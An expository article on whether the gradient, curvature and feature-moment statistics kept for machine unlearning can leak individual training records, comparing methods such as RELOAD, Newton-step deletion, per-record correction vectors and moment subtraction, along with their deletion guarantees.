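# Privacy of Stored Gradient and Jacobian Statistics: What They Reveal About Individual Training Records

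## Which statistics are kept after training, and who might see them

Stored gradient and Jacobian statistics are numerical summaries of training data (sums, matrices and long vectors) that an organisation keeps after training a machine-learning model so that it can change the model later without retraining it. Researchers disagree about whether these statistics are a safe substitute for the raw data or personal data in another form.

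The main reason for keeping these statistics is to help delete people's data. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation require companies to erase a person's data on request, but erasing the file may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from the model. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete the models and algorithms it had derived from the data of users who had closed their accounts. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, read the order as a sign that companies may have to retrain their models after a deletion. Retraining a large model can take weeks and cost millions. The cheaper alternative is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain records.

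A record is one training example, usually one person's data. The forget set contains the records to remove, and the retain set contains the rest. A cache is any statistic an organisation computes from the training data and keeps after training so it can update the model later.

A cache is needed because the trained model and the forget set do not always contain enough information to work out the retrained model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same trained model yet require very different models once the same records are removed. For example, an average of 6 may come from five numbers or from fifty. Removing a 10 leaves an average of 5 in the first case and about 5.9 in the second, so finding the new average also requires a record of the count. Radić and colleagues conclude that ordinary training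 may discard information that deletion needs later.

### Training and its derivatives

A model is a function $f(x; w)$ that turns an input $x$, such as an image, into $C$ outputs, such as a score for each of ten digits. The vector $w$ holds its $d$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function $\ell$ compares the outputs with the correct answer $y$ and returns a single number, large when the outputs are badly wrong. Training looks for parameters that make the total loss over the $n$ records small:

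$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

The per-record gradient $g_i(w)$ is the derivative of the loss on record $i$ with respect to the parameters. It has $d$ entries, and each entry gives the rate at which that record's loss would rise if one parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent draws a batch of $B$ records, averages their gradients, moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats:

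$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{i \in \text{batch } t} g_i(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. In this plain form of training, a record affects the final parameters only through its gradients.

The Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, with $C$ rows and $d$ columns. By the chain rule, the gradient is $g_i = J_i^{T} r_i$, where $r_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For half the squared error, $r_i$ is the prediction minus the target. A gradient therefore combines how the outputs depend on the parameters at this input with how wrong the outputs were. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) derives the Jacobian of a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. This Jacobian consists of copies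 of the input padded with zeros, so in a one-layer model, a record's Jacobian is the record's features repeated.

The Hessian $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on record $i$. It has $d$ rows and $d$ columns and describes curvature, that is, how fast the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. Hessians of neural networks are awkward to work with, partly because the loss can curve downwards in some directions, so practitioners often substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix:

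$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{T} \Lambda_i J_i$$

The $C \times C$ matrix $\Lambda_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The formula treats the model as linear in its parameters near the current point. For half the squared error, $\Lambda_i$ is the identity matrix. For the usual classification loss, it depends only on the predicted probabilities, so the correct answer $y_i$ does not directly enter the matrix in either case. The simplest case is a linear model with one output and squared error, where $G$ is the Gram matrix $X^{T}X$, the sum over records of each feature vector multiplied by its own transpose.

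### Deletion in one step

These derivatives yield a formula for deletion. Suppose training has reached the exact minimum $\hat w$ of the total loss. At a minimum the gradients of all the records sum to zero, so the retain set's gradients must cancel the forget set's. Writing $R$ for the retain set and $U$ for the forget set,

$$\sum_{i \in R} g_i(\hat w) = -\sum_{i \in U} g_i(\hat w)$$

Anyone with the forget set can thus compute the slope of the remaining loss without touching the records that stay. Newton's method, a standard way to find a minimum, moves the parameters by minus the inverse curvature times the slope. The two minus signs cancel:

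$$w_{\text{new}} = \hat w + H_R^{-1} \sum_{i \in U} g_i(\hat w), \qquad H_R = H - \sum_{i \in U} H_i(\hat w)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian summed over all the records. The new parameters equal the old ones plus the inverse retain-set Hessian times the summed forget-set gradient.

For example, if the training records are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, fitting a single parameter $w$ with the loss $(w - z)^2$ gives their average, 6. The record to be forgotten is 10, and its gradient at $w = 6$ is $2(6-10) = -8$. Each record's loss has a second derivative of 2, so the second derivatives for the four retained records sum to 8. The formula then gives an updated parameter of $6 + (-8)/8 = 5$, which is the average of the retained records.

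The operator saves work by computing $H$ only once, after training, since it does not depend on who will ask for deletion. When a request arrives, the operator needs only the parameters, the stored matrix and the records to forget. Sekhari and colleagues stress that the memory and time per deletion grow with $d$ and not with $n$, whereas retraining has to read every remaining record, usually many times.

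Golatkar, Achille and colleagues point out in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* that the deletion step is exact for a quadratic loss. For other losses it is an approximation. Sekhari and colleagues bound the error for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least $\lambda$ everywhere. If $m$ of the $n$ training records are deleted, the new parameters lie within $2ML^2m^2/(\lambda^3 n^2)$ of the retrained ones, where $L$ limits the size of the gradients and $M$ limits how fast the curvature changes. Deleting ten times as many records therefore makes the bound a hundred times looser. To mask the gap, Sekhari and colleagues add random noise of matching size to the parameters that the operator releases. The stored Hessian remains exact, and whether a deletion guarantee should also cover it is disputed.

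Deep networks fit these assumptions poorly. Their training rarely stops at an exact minimum, and their Hessians may have no inverse. For a network of 11 million parameters, small by current standards, the matrix would also fill about 500 terabytes at four bytes a number. Golatkar and colleagues avoided storing it by training a linearised version of a network, whose loss is quadratic, on the deletable data. They then found the Newton step by a short optimisation over the retain set, which took two or three passes compared with 50 for retraining. This method still needs the retained records, which a cache would let an operator do without.

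### Five kinds of cache

The smallest cache is the summed gradient at the final parameters, $\sum_i g_i$, which takes $d$ numbers, the same as the model. At an exact minimum it would be zero and therefore useless, but training usually stops before reaching one. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds RELOAD, an unlearning method, on this one vector.

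A Hessian or Gauss-Newton curvature matrix for a model with $d$ parameters has $d^2$ entries, which is too many to store for most networks, so engineers store compressed forms. K-FAC, the best-known form, ignores interactions between layers and replaces each layer's block with two small matrices, as *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) explains. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion numbers to two million. One of the two matrices is a Gram matrix, the sum over records of the layer's input vector times its transpose.

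The natural statistics to cache for a linear model, including a linear last layer on top of a fixed network, are the feature and target moments $X^{T}X$ and $X^{T}Y$, where the rows of $X$ are the records' features and the rows of $Y$ are their targets. With $k$ features and $C$ targets per record, they take $k^2 + kC$ numbers. They determine the least-squares solution, and an operator deletes a record by subtracting its terms from both matrices.

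A different design keeps one correction vector for every record, $n \times d$ numbers in all. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, derive the vector by comparing two imaginary training runs, one with record $u$ and one without it, that start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order. Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between the two sets of parameters after step $t$. It starts at zero. At a step whose batch does not contain $u$, the gap changes only because the curvature reshapes it:

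$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ the average Hessian of the batch. At a step whose batch does contain $u$, the gap also gains $(\eta/B)\,g_u(w_t)$, the push that the record gave to the real run and would not have given to the imaginary one. After the last step the accumulated gap is the correction vector $a_u$: every gradient that the record ever produced, carried forward through the rest of training and added up. Automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by a Hessian without building the matrix, so the computation never stores one.

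To delete the record, the operator then adds $a_u$ and some noise to the parameters. To delete several records, the operator adds the vector for each one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Qiao and colleagues removed a fifth of the records one at a time. With a logistic regression of 7,850 parameters, this took 0.0073 seconds in total, against 509 seconds for the Newton step. With a small network of 21,840 parameters, it took 0.0268 seconds, while the Newton step took 5,810 seconds, several times longer than retraining. The small network was 2.25 percentage points less accurate than a retrained one when the records were removed this way, and 10.25 points less accurate when they were removed with the Newton step.

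They also report that the vectors take less storage than the Hessian for the logistic regression, 0.03 gigabytes against 0.23, but this advantage depends on the size of the training set. At four bytes a number, 0.03 gigabytes holds only about a thousand vectors. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and storing vectors for all of them would take about eight times the space of the Hessian.

These vectors matter for privacy mainly because each one is computed from a single record's gradients rather than aggregated across records. The operator must store each vector under its record's identity to find it when a deletion request arrives. Other people's data affect the vector only through the curvature, which transforms the record's gradients without adding anyone else's to them. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the vectors may bring additional privacy risks, and suggest that users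 keep their own and submit them with deletion requests. They also propose storing one vector per user when each user contributes many records, which saves space but still ties each vector to one person.

The last kind of cache is a saved training history. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) stores the parameters and the gradient at every one of $T$ training steps, which takes $2Td$ numbers. To delete records, it replays training, estimating most of the new gradients from the old ones and recomputing them in full only every few steps. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 6.5 times over retraining. The full recomputations need the training data, so the data must be kept along with the cache. Amnesiac unlearning, from 2021, saves the parameter changes that particular batches caused and later undoes the changes from batches that contained forget-set records.

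DeltaGrad and Amnesiac unlearning now serve mostly as baselines. Huang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning with Minimal Gradient Dependence for High Unlearning Ratios*, tested both on MNIST with 5 per cent of the records deleted. Test accuracy was 0.78 for DeltaGrad and 0.29 for Amnesiac unlearning, compared with 0.85 for retraining. Their own method, which uses only the last stretch of training, reached 0.82. They also object to keeping long gradient histories because old gradients retain sensitive information about the deleted records.

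The sizes below are for the 7,850-parameter logistic regression on all 60,000 MNIST images, assuming 15 passes in batches of 32 for the history.

| Cache | Numbers stored | Size in this example | What each stored item sums over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gradient | $d$ | 7,850 | all records |
| Curvature matrix | $d^2$ | 62 million | all records |
| Feature and target moments | $k^2 + kC$ | 624,000 | all records |
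| Correction vectors | $nd$ | 471 million | one record |
| Training history | $2Td$ | 442 million | one batch of 32 |

The images contain 47 million pixel values. The correction vectors and the history each hold nine or ten times that many numbers, so "summary" describes them only loosely.

### What counts as exposure

In reconstruction, the simplest kind of leak, an attacker who holds a cache produces a guess $\hat x$. The attack succeeds if $\hat x$ is close to some real record $x_i$, and closer than a guess based only on general knowledge of such data would be. Gradient inversion is reconstruction from gradients.

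In membership inference, the attacker already has a candidate record $z$ and wants to decide whether it was in the training set $S$. This can do harm even if the attacker learns no new features of the record. For example, if every record in $S$ came from patients of one clinic, membership reveals that the person was a patient there. Two rates measure the attacker's success: the share of members correctly identified and the share of non-members wrongly labeled as members. Random guessing makes the two rates equal.

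Differential privacy is a guarantee rather than an attack. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ by one record and any set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(S') \in E] + \delta$$

Under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data barely changes the distribution of outputs when both parameters are small. This limits membership inference. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attacker who wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7 per cent of members. An exact sum has no randomness, so it cannot give this guarantee at any useful values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, however many records it covers.

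Unlearning guarantees use the same inequality to compare a model trained on a record that was later deleted with a model trained without that record. The strength of such a guarantee depends on its parameters. Qiao and colleagues ran the deletions on their small network with $\varepsilon = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Since $e^{100}$ exceeds $10^{43}$, the inequality rules out almost nothing at these values.

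### Who might hold a copy

Newatia and colleagues divide a person's exposure into dataset risk, which comes from an institution storing the data, and model risk, which comes from having trained a model on it. Both accumulate for as long as the data or the model exists. They have in mind ordinary breaches by criminals who break into a database and curious health workers who open records they shouldn't read. A cache doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is derived from training but stored like a dataset. The risk from a breached cache depends on what else the intruder has.

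A thief who steals one copy of the cache has a single snapshot of it, usually along with the model, because a gradient means little without the parameters at which it was computed. The thief does not have the raw records or any earlier version.

An insider with several versions of a statistic, perhaps from routine backups, can learn about a record by comparing a version computed with it to one computed without it. This is called a differencing attack. In the example of the five numbers, the old average and count give a total of 30 and the new ones give 20, so the deleted number was 10.

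An insider who also holds the retain set does not even need a second version. Such a person can compute the retained records' gradients at the stored parameters and take them away from the cached sum:

$$\sum_{i \in U} g_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - \sum_{i \in R} g_i$$

RELOAD performs this subtraction to unlearn data, so the operator's staff already have the tools to do it. If the forget set is one record, the result is that record's gradient alone.

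An outsider can only query published models or download their parameters, but may be able to compare versions from before and after a deletion. Qiao and colleagues deleted 5 per cent of the data and tested membership attacks on their unlearned model. It resisted an attack that queries only the unlearned model. An attack that queries both versions worked well when they added no noise, as it did against full retraining, but moderate noise weakened it. Neither attack uses the stored vectors. Someone who stole those vectors would hardly need membership inference, because a file with one labelled vector per person already lists who was in the data.

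## The case for keeping aggregates instead of records

A file with one labelled vector per person is hard to defend as anonymous. A sum over 50,000 people is a different matter, and several lines of research treat such sums as safe to keep once the records are gone. Newatia and colleagues argue for this most directly, and they start from the length of time that an institution holds a record. Their formula adds up the dataset risk $R_D$ and the model risk $R_M$ that a person bears up to time $T$:

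$$\int_0^T \big(R_D(t) + R_M(t)\big)\,dt$$

Most unlearning methods take the forget set as an input, so the institution must keep a person's record after the person has asked for its deletion. Unlearning takes a lot of computation, so institutions often let requests pile up and process them together, which can take months. The GDPR permits this temporary retention. Newatia and colleagues think that lawmakers cannot demand anything stricter until the technology allows it. They offer RELOAD as a step in that direction. With RELOAD, the institution erases the record as soon as the request arrives and removes its influence from the model later.

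### Partially-blind unlearning

In partially-blind unlearning, the algorithm receives the trained model, the retain set and an auxiliary object computed from the full training set, such as a summed gradient or a summary of features. It does not receive the forget set itself. Its output should be close to the model that retraining on the retain set would give.

The definition requires that recovering individual forget-set records from the auxiliary object be "difficult in a practical sense", either because the object leaks little about any one record or because the computation is too hard. Newatia and colleagues explicitly do not require a proof that recovery is impossible, so an exact sum can qualify even though it could never satisfy differential privacy.

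A practical standard can be reasonable. People rely on public-key encryption because years of published attacks have failed, even though nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. But a claim of practical difficulty deserves confidence only to the extent that people have tried seriously to refute it and failed.

### How RELOAD works

The operator stores $G$, the summed gradient at the final parameters $\hat w$. When a deletion request arrives, the operator erases the forget set and subtracts the retain set's gradient from $G$ to get the forget set's gradient, $u$.

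The subtraction is exact if the loss is a plain sum over records. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each record's values using the other records in its batch, so the records' gradients are not fully separate. Newatia and colleagues report that the mismatch is negligible in practice.

The next step is gradient ascent, which moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set:

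$$w' = \hat w + \eta_p\, u$$

Here $\eta_p$ is the step size. The operator can take only one such step, because $u$ describes the slope only at $\hat w$. A second step would need a new forget-set gradient, which the operator can't compute because the forget set no longer exists.

One step does not remove everything, so RELOAD also resets some of the parameters. It gives each parameter $k$ a "knowledge value",

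$$K_k = \frac{|u_k| + \epsilon}{|G_k| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low value means that the loss on the forget set is nearly flat in that parameter, relative to the total loss. Newatia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training has already fitted the parameter closely to the forget set. In their image-classification tests, the operator replaces the tenth of the parameters with the lowest values by fresh starting values. The last step is to train the damaged model on the retain set until it converges again.

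In one experiment, these steps removed the digit 8 from a network trained to read house numbers. After the ascent step, the network still ranked 8 as the most likely label for an image of an 8. The top label changed to 2 only after the reset, and the final training restored the separation between the other digits.

RELOAD still works if training ends so near a minimum that $G$ is almost zero, because $u$ can still be large. The denominator of the knowledge value is then about $\epsilon$ for every parameter, so the ranking depends on $u$ alone. This helps the case for the cache, since the stored vector contributes less as training gets closer to a minimum. But a small vector may still be informative, because an attacker can reverse a uniform scaling, such as dividing every entry by a thousand.

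### Results on CIFAR-100

Newatia and colleagues tested RELOAD on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a ResNet-18 network and ten random seeds. They deleted either a random 10 per cent of the training images or 100 images from a single class. The deleted images are called the forget set, and the benchmark is a model retrained without them. In the table, the accuracy gap is the difference from the benchmark in accuracy on the forget set, in percentage points. The attack gap is the difference from the benchmark in the success rate of a membership inference attack on the forget set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cost is the running time as a share of retraining time. Lower is better in every column.

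| Method | Reads the forget set | Accuracy gap, random 10% | Accuracy gap, 100 from one class | Attack gap, random 10% | Attack gap, 100 from one class | Cost, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELOAD | no | 0.30 | 3.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | no | 16.46 | 16.84 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| CF-k (fine-tunes the last layers) | no | 18.01 | 21.84 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
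| EU-k (resets and retrains the last layers) | no | 17.93 | 21.95 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | yes | 18.77 | 23.33 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| SCRUB (trains away from the old model on the forget set) | yes | 18.85 | 27.55 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| SSD (shrinks weights important to the forget set) | yes | 74.17 | 68.67 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| SalUn (retrains such weights on random labels) | yes | 13.14 | 12.08 | – | 0.02 | 0.16 |
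| Fisher forgetting (curvature-based update) | unclear | 22.99 | 10.72 | – | 0.03 | 1.78 |

The paper gives attack gaps of 7.39 and 7.27 for the two blank entries, which cannot be right on a scale from 0 to 1. It also classifies Fisher forgetting as partially blind in one place and as dependent on the forget set in another.

The retrained model correctly classified 74.89 per cent of the randomly deleted images without having seen them, and RELOAD came within a third of a point of that figure. Fine-tuning on the retain set is the most useful comparison, since it uses neither the forget set nor a cache, and it was off by 16 points. Storing one vector the size of the model seems to help a great deal, although some of the gain may come from resetting parameters across the whole network. The advantage is smaller elsewhere, and on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, fine-tuning came slightly closer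 to the retrained model than RELOAD did when the forget set was a random 10 per cent.

The attack gaps are weaker evidence. When the forget set came from a single class, the attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time against the retrained model, which had not been trained on those images, so the attack must be detecting something other than membership. The attacker also sees only the unlearned model, so a small gap is a sign that the deletion worked, but it is not evidence about what someone could learn from the stored gradient.

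RELOAD's results on language models are not evidence about the cache either. Computing gradients over a language model's full training set takes too much computation, so the language-model version stores none and instead uses prompts about the subject to be forgotten. Newatia and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the privacy guarantee, because the prompts reveal what the operator is deleting.

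### Why a summed gradient might be safe

The argument that $G$ meets the practical standard rests on research into federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending gradients to a server while the data stay on the devices. Researchers have studied whether the server can reconstruct the data from the gradients. Newatia and colleagues cite this work and give three reasons why such reconstruction attacks should fail against their cache.

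One argument for keeping aggregates is that inversion attacks need to know the batch size, because they search for a set of inputs whose gradients add up to the observed vector. Newatia and colleagues say that someone attacking the cache lacks this number. For a sum over the whole training set, however, it is the number of training records, which is seldom secret.

They also point out that some attacks rely on restrictive assumptions, for example that no two records in the batch share a label. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a gradient summed over the whole training set violates that assumption for every label.

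Finally, they note that even successful attacks produce poor images. Citing a 2020 study by Geiping and colleagues, they describe most of the reconstructions as unrecognisable and a small portion as bearing a limited resemblance to the originals. This is reassuring for the average person in a dataset, but less so for those whose images can be partly reconstructed.

Another argument for keeping aggregates, which the paper does not make, is that a summed gradient has far fewer entries than the training set has pixel values. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 contain about 154 million pixel values, and a ResNet-18 gradient has about 11 million entries. An attacker who treats each entry as an equation has about fourteen unknowns for every equation, so a huge number of different datasets would fit the cache equally well. Knowing what photographs look like rules out most of them, but not obviously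 enough to leave only one. The argument holds only while the sum covers the whole training set, because a forget set of 100 images has about 307,000 pixel values, fewer than the gradient's 11 million entries.

The experiments in the paper's appendices measure how well RELOAD's deletion works with a half-precision copy of the gradient, on a transformer network, after further training on new images, with only part of the retain set, and on census records. None of them tests an attack on the stored gradient. The claim that the cache is safe to keep is therefore an extrapolation from federated learning, where gradients usually cover small batches, to a sum over an entire training set. That difference probably helps the operator, but the paper doesn't measure how much.

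### Keeping moments instead of gradients

The argument is stronger for feature moments, because for some models they make the raw data redundant. Analytic continual learning is the clearest example. Continual learning means training a model on data that arrive in stages, without going back to earlier stages. To keep the model from losing what it learned earlier, practitioners usually store some old examples and train on them again. The analytic approach freezes a pretrained network, uses it to turn each input into a feature vector, and fits only a linear classifier on top.

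Voss, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank*, set out what such a learner keeps. If $\Phi_j$ holds the feature vectors from stage $j$ and $Y_j$ their labels, then after stage $t$ the learner has two running sums, from which it computes the classifier $W_t$:

$$\Sigma_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Phi_j^{T}\Phi_j, \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Phi_j^{T} Y_j, \qquad W_t = (\Sigma_t + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\Gamma_t$$

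$\Sigma_t$ is the feature autocorrelation matrix, also called the Gram matrix of the features, and $\gamma$ is a constant that keeps the solution stable. The learner gets the same classifier as it would from all the data at once with the same $\gamma$, whatever order the data came in. It can therefore discard the raw samples after each stage without losing accuracy.

Voss and colleagues compress $\Sigma_t$ to save memory, keeping its diagonal exactly and approximating the rest. With 10,000 features, the full matrix takes 381.5 mebibytes, however many records it covers. On five image benchmarks, compression reduced the learner's total storage by about 91 per cent, with accuracy within 0.09 points of the uncompressed version.

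Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) bring privacy into the argument in *AL-GNN*, which applies the approach to graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. They argue that storing past graph data may be unacceptable where privacy matters. Their method stores no past samples, and they describe it as "naturally compatible with privacy-constrained deployment settings". It does store the inverse $(Z^{T}Z + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where the rows of $Z$ are the features of the training records. Anyone who knows $\gamma$ can invert this matrix again and recover $Z^{T}Z$, so storing the inverse adds no privacy protection.

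They report results on accuracy, forgetting and speed, such as 10 per cent better average performance on one citation dataset and nearly halved training time. They claim that the method is compatible with privacy because it stores no samples, which assumes that the matrix is harmless. The experiments are also less demanding than this claim suggests, because in the standard protocol they follow, the graph and every node's attributes remain available throughout and only the labels arrive in stages. The experiments therefore show that a matrix can replace old labelled examples when the underlying data has not been deleted.

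The assumption that moments are harmless has some basis, because different sets of records can have the same moments. For example, the records 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a count of 5, a sum of 30 and a sum of squares of 220, and so do the records 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Someone who steals only these three moments cannot tell which set produced them, and if the records can be fractions, infinitely many other sets fit as well.

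### Deleting by subtracting moments

Analytical Dynamics Excision, or *ADE* (He and Zhang, 2026), uses moments to delete the influence of training data from world models, which are networks that learn to simulate an environment so that a robot or program can plan in it. Such a model may have learned from poisoned data or from physics that no longer applies. For each layer that ADE may later edit, the operator caches the number of training steps $n$ and the sums of the layer's inputs and of their outer products. For layers that make predictions, the operator also caches the corresponding sums with the targets. After training, the operator discards the raw data whose influence will stay in the model.

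When a deletion request arrives, the operator runs the forget set through the network once, computes the same moments for it, and subtracts them from the cache. The result is exact apart from rounding. He and Zhang use double precision because subtracting a few thousand steps from totals over a million steps would otherwise lose too many digits. World models carry a memory from one step to the next, so He and Zhang also subtract the later steps in the same episode. From the remaining moments, ADE computes the directions in which the retained data vary. It removes the network's response to directions that only the forget set used, then refits the prediction layers with a formula, without further training.

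The method worked well on simulated robots. A planted trigger reversed the predicted velocity in every test on two of the three robots before deletion, and never did so afterwards. Deletion took four seconds on average, less than a quarter of the time fine-tuning took.

He and Zhang present ADE as a way to repair models. They measure prediction, planning and control, but their main experiments do not test any attack on the cached moments, and the work uses no personal data. It is useful to the privacy debate because it shows that an operator can delete data accurately after discarding the retain set, which RELOAD cannot do.

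However, ADE needs the forget set, so its requirements are the reverse of RELOAD's. If an institution had discarded all its raw data, people who wanted their records deleted would have to supply them again. That may be reasonable for a form someone filled in, but it is less practical for browsing histories and other data that people rarely keep.

### Comparing a cache with the data it replaces

If a cache of aggregates really replaces the records, it cannot make the people in them worse off, even if it leaks information about them. The cache is a fixed function of the records, so an attacker who has the records can compute the cache and learn anything it reveals. A thief who takes the raw data can read every feature and label directly, while a thief who takes only the cache has to mount an attack that may fail and can at best recover the same data.

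In analytic continual learning and ADE, the cache can replace the records of everyone who stays in the model. In RELOAD it replaces much less, because the operator needs the whole retain set for the subtraction and for the final training. If the operator trains the model further on new data, they must also recompute the gradient over the old and new data together. Newatia and colleagues accept that this means storing the full training set until someone asks for deletion, and they argue that organisations keep their datasets anyway for debugging and compliance. Until a person asks for deletion, the cache is therefore stored in addition to their record, which gives a thief more to steal. It replaces the record only from the day of the request.

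Even for them, the size of the benefit depends on the alternative. With methods such as SalUn and SCRUB, an institution would have to keep the record until the unlearning is done. Retraining uses only the retain set, so the institution could erase the record on the day of the request and retrain when it had the computing time. Compared with that policy, RELOAD's cache does not get the record erased any sooner, but it saves about 88 per cent of the computation on random CIFAR-100 deletions and may shorten the period in which the old model stays in use.

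The sum of risks that Newatia and colleagues use has no term for the cache, which amounts to assuming that its risk is zero. Suppose instead that a stolen cache carries a risk $R_C$ per month. Replacing a record that the institution would have held for $T$ months with a cache that it holds for $T'$ months lowers the person's exposure only if

$$R_C\,T' < R_D\,T$$

If the record would have been kept for three months until the next round of unlearning, and the old gradient stays on a server for five years, the gradient has to be less than a twentieth as risky per month as the record. The operator can shorten $T'$ by computing a new gradient over the retain set after each deletion and destroying the old one. With moments over fixed features, the subtraction that deletes a record also produces the new cache, so the operator only has to destroy the old version and its backups.

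## Whether a deletion guarantee must cover the stored statistics

Most unlearning guarantees compare the updated model with a retrained one and do not cover anything else the operator stores. They therefore do not require the operator to update a cache or destroy its old versions. Some researchers accept this because the public sees only the models, and ordinary security can protect the rest. Others argue that an operator has not deleted a person's data while it still holds a statistic that the data influenced.

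### Certifying only the published model

Sekhari and colleagues give a standard form of the narrower guarantee. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $\bar A$ the deletion algorithm and $T(S)$ the statistics that the operator keeps from the training set $S$. For every forget set $U$ of at most $m$ records and every set $W$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\bar A(U, A(S), T(S)) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\bar A(\emptyset, A(S \setminus U), T(S \setminus U)) \in W] + \delta$$

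and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. On the left, the operator trains on everyone and then deletes $U$. On the right, the operator trains without $U$ and receives an empty request. The statistics are an input on both sides, but the inequality compares only the resulting models.

The definition places no limit on what $T$ contains and does not require $T$ to protect privacy. An operator could keep every record forever, retrain from scratch at each deletion request and satisfy the guarantee with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. Sekhari and colleagues exclude this option because it takes too much storage. In their method, $T(S)$ is only the Hessian, and the learner discards the dataset after training.

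Keeping the Hessian gives an operator a larger deletion capacity, which is the number of records the operator can delete while the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. The alternative, training with differential privacy, masks the influence of any $m$ records in advance, so the operator needs neither a cache nor an update.

The difference comes from the amount of noise. Removing $m$ of $n$ records moves the trained parameters by an amount proportional to $m/n$, and differential privacy has to mask that whole movement. The Newton step leaves only its error to mask, which is proportional to $m^2/n^2$. Noise in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt d$ times as long as it is in one, and the model stays accurate only while the total length is small:

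$$\sqrt d\,\frac{m}{n} \lesssim 1 \;\Rightarrow\; m \lesssim \frac{n}{d^{1/2}}, \qquad\qquad \sqrt d\,\frac{m^2}{n^2} \lesssim 1 \;\Rightarrow\; m \lesssim \frac{n}{d^{1/4}}$$

With a million records and 10,000 parameters, and leaving constants aside, differential privacy allows about 10,000 deletions and the Newton step about 100,000.

Differential privacy protects everyone in the training set, including people who never ask for deletion, while the Newton step protects only people whose records are deleted, and only against someone who sees the model without the Hessian.

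Sekhari and colleagues also analyze only a single batch of deletion requests and leave a stream of requests to future work. To handle later requests, an operator could subtract the deleted records' terms from the Hessian, but the remaining terms would still be second derivatives at the old parameters, which the deleted records helped determine.

### Keeping a secret state

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) makes the choice between the two kinds of guarantee explicit. In its method, the operator runs gradient descent until the parameters are close to the minimum, adds Gaussian noise and publishes the noisy parameters. After a deletion request, the operator runs more steps on the remaining records, adds fresh noise and publishes again.

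The new steps can start from the exact parameters or from the noisy published ones. If they start from the exact parameters, the operator has to store those as a secret state, which the guarantee does not cover. Neel and colleagues call the version without a secret state perfect unlearning, because everything the algorithm saves between requests is then nearly indistinguishable from what it would have saved after retraining. Their secret state is a parameter vector, but the same distinction applies to a stored Hessian or a summed gradient.

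Perfect unlearning takes more computation because the noisy parameters are further from the minimum. For strongly convex losses, the number of extra steps at the $i$-th deletion is

$$\frac{\ln \ln (4di/\delta)}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the factor by which each step shrinks the distance to the minimum. If the greatest curvature is ten times the least, $\rho$ is 9/11. With 7,850 parameters and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives 16 extra steps for the first deletion and 17 for the thousandth. The theorem also sets a minimum for the other steps, about 45 at $\varepsilon = 1$, so that the descent can recover from the noise. These numbers are modest, though each step reads all the remaining records. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues found no perfect method with useful parameters and offer only methods with a secret state.

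They acknowledge that a secret state requires more trust in the security of the training system, but they treat this as separate from privacy. Systems without a secret state can still leak if an attacker compares the models from before and after a deletion. Their published models satisfy differential privacy, so an attacker who sees a few of them learns little about any record. This protects well against outsiders, but not against a thief or curious employee who copies the secret state, and those are the main people who could misuse a cache.

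### Requests that depend on published models

Deletion guarantees often assume that deletion requests don't depend on the published models, but people may request deletion because of what a model reveals about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung et al., 2021) shows that such requests can break the guarantee when a system stores random choices it made during training.

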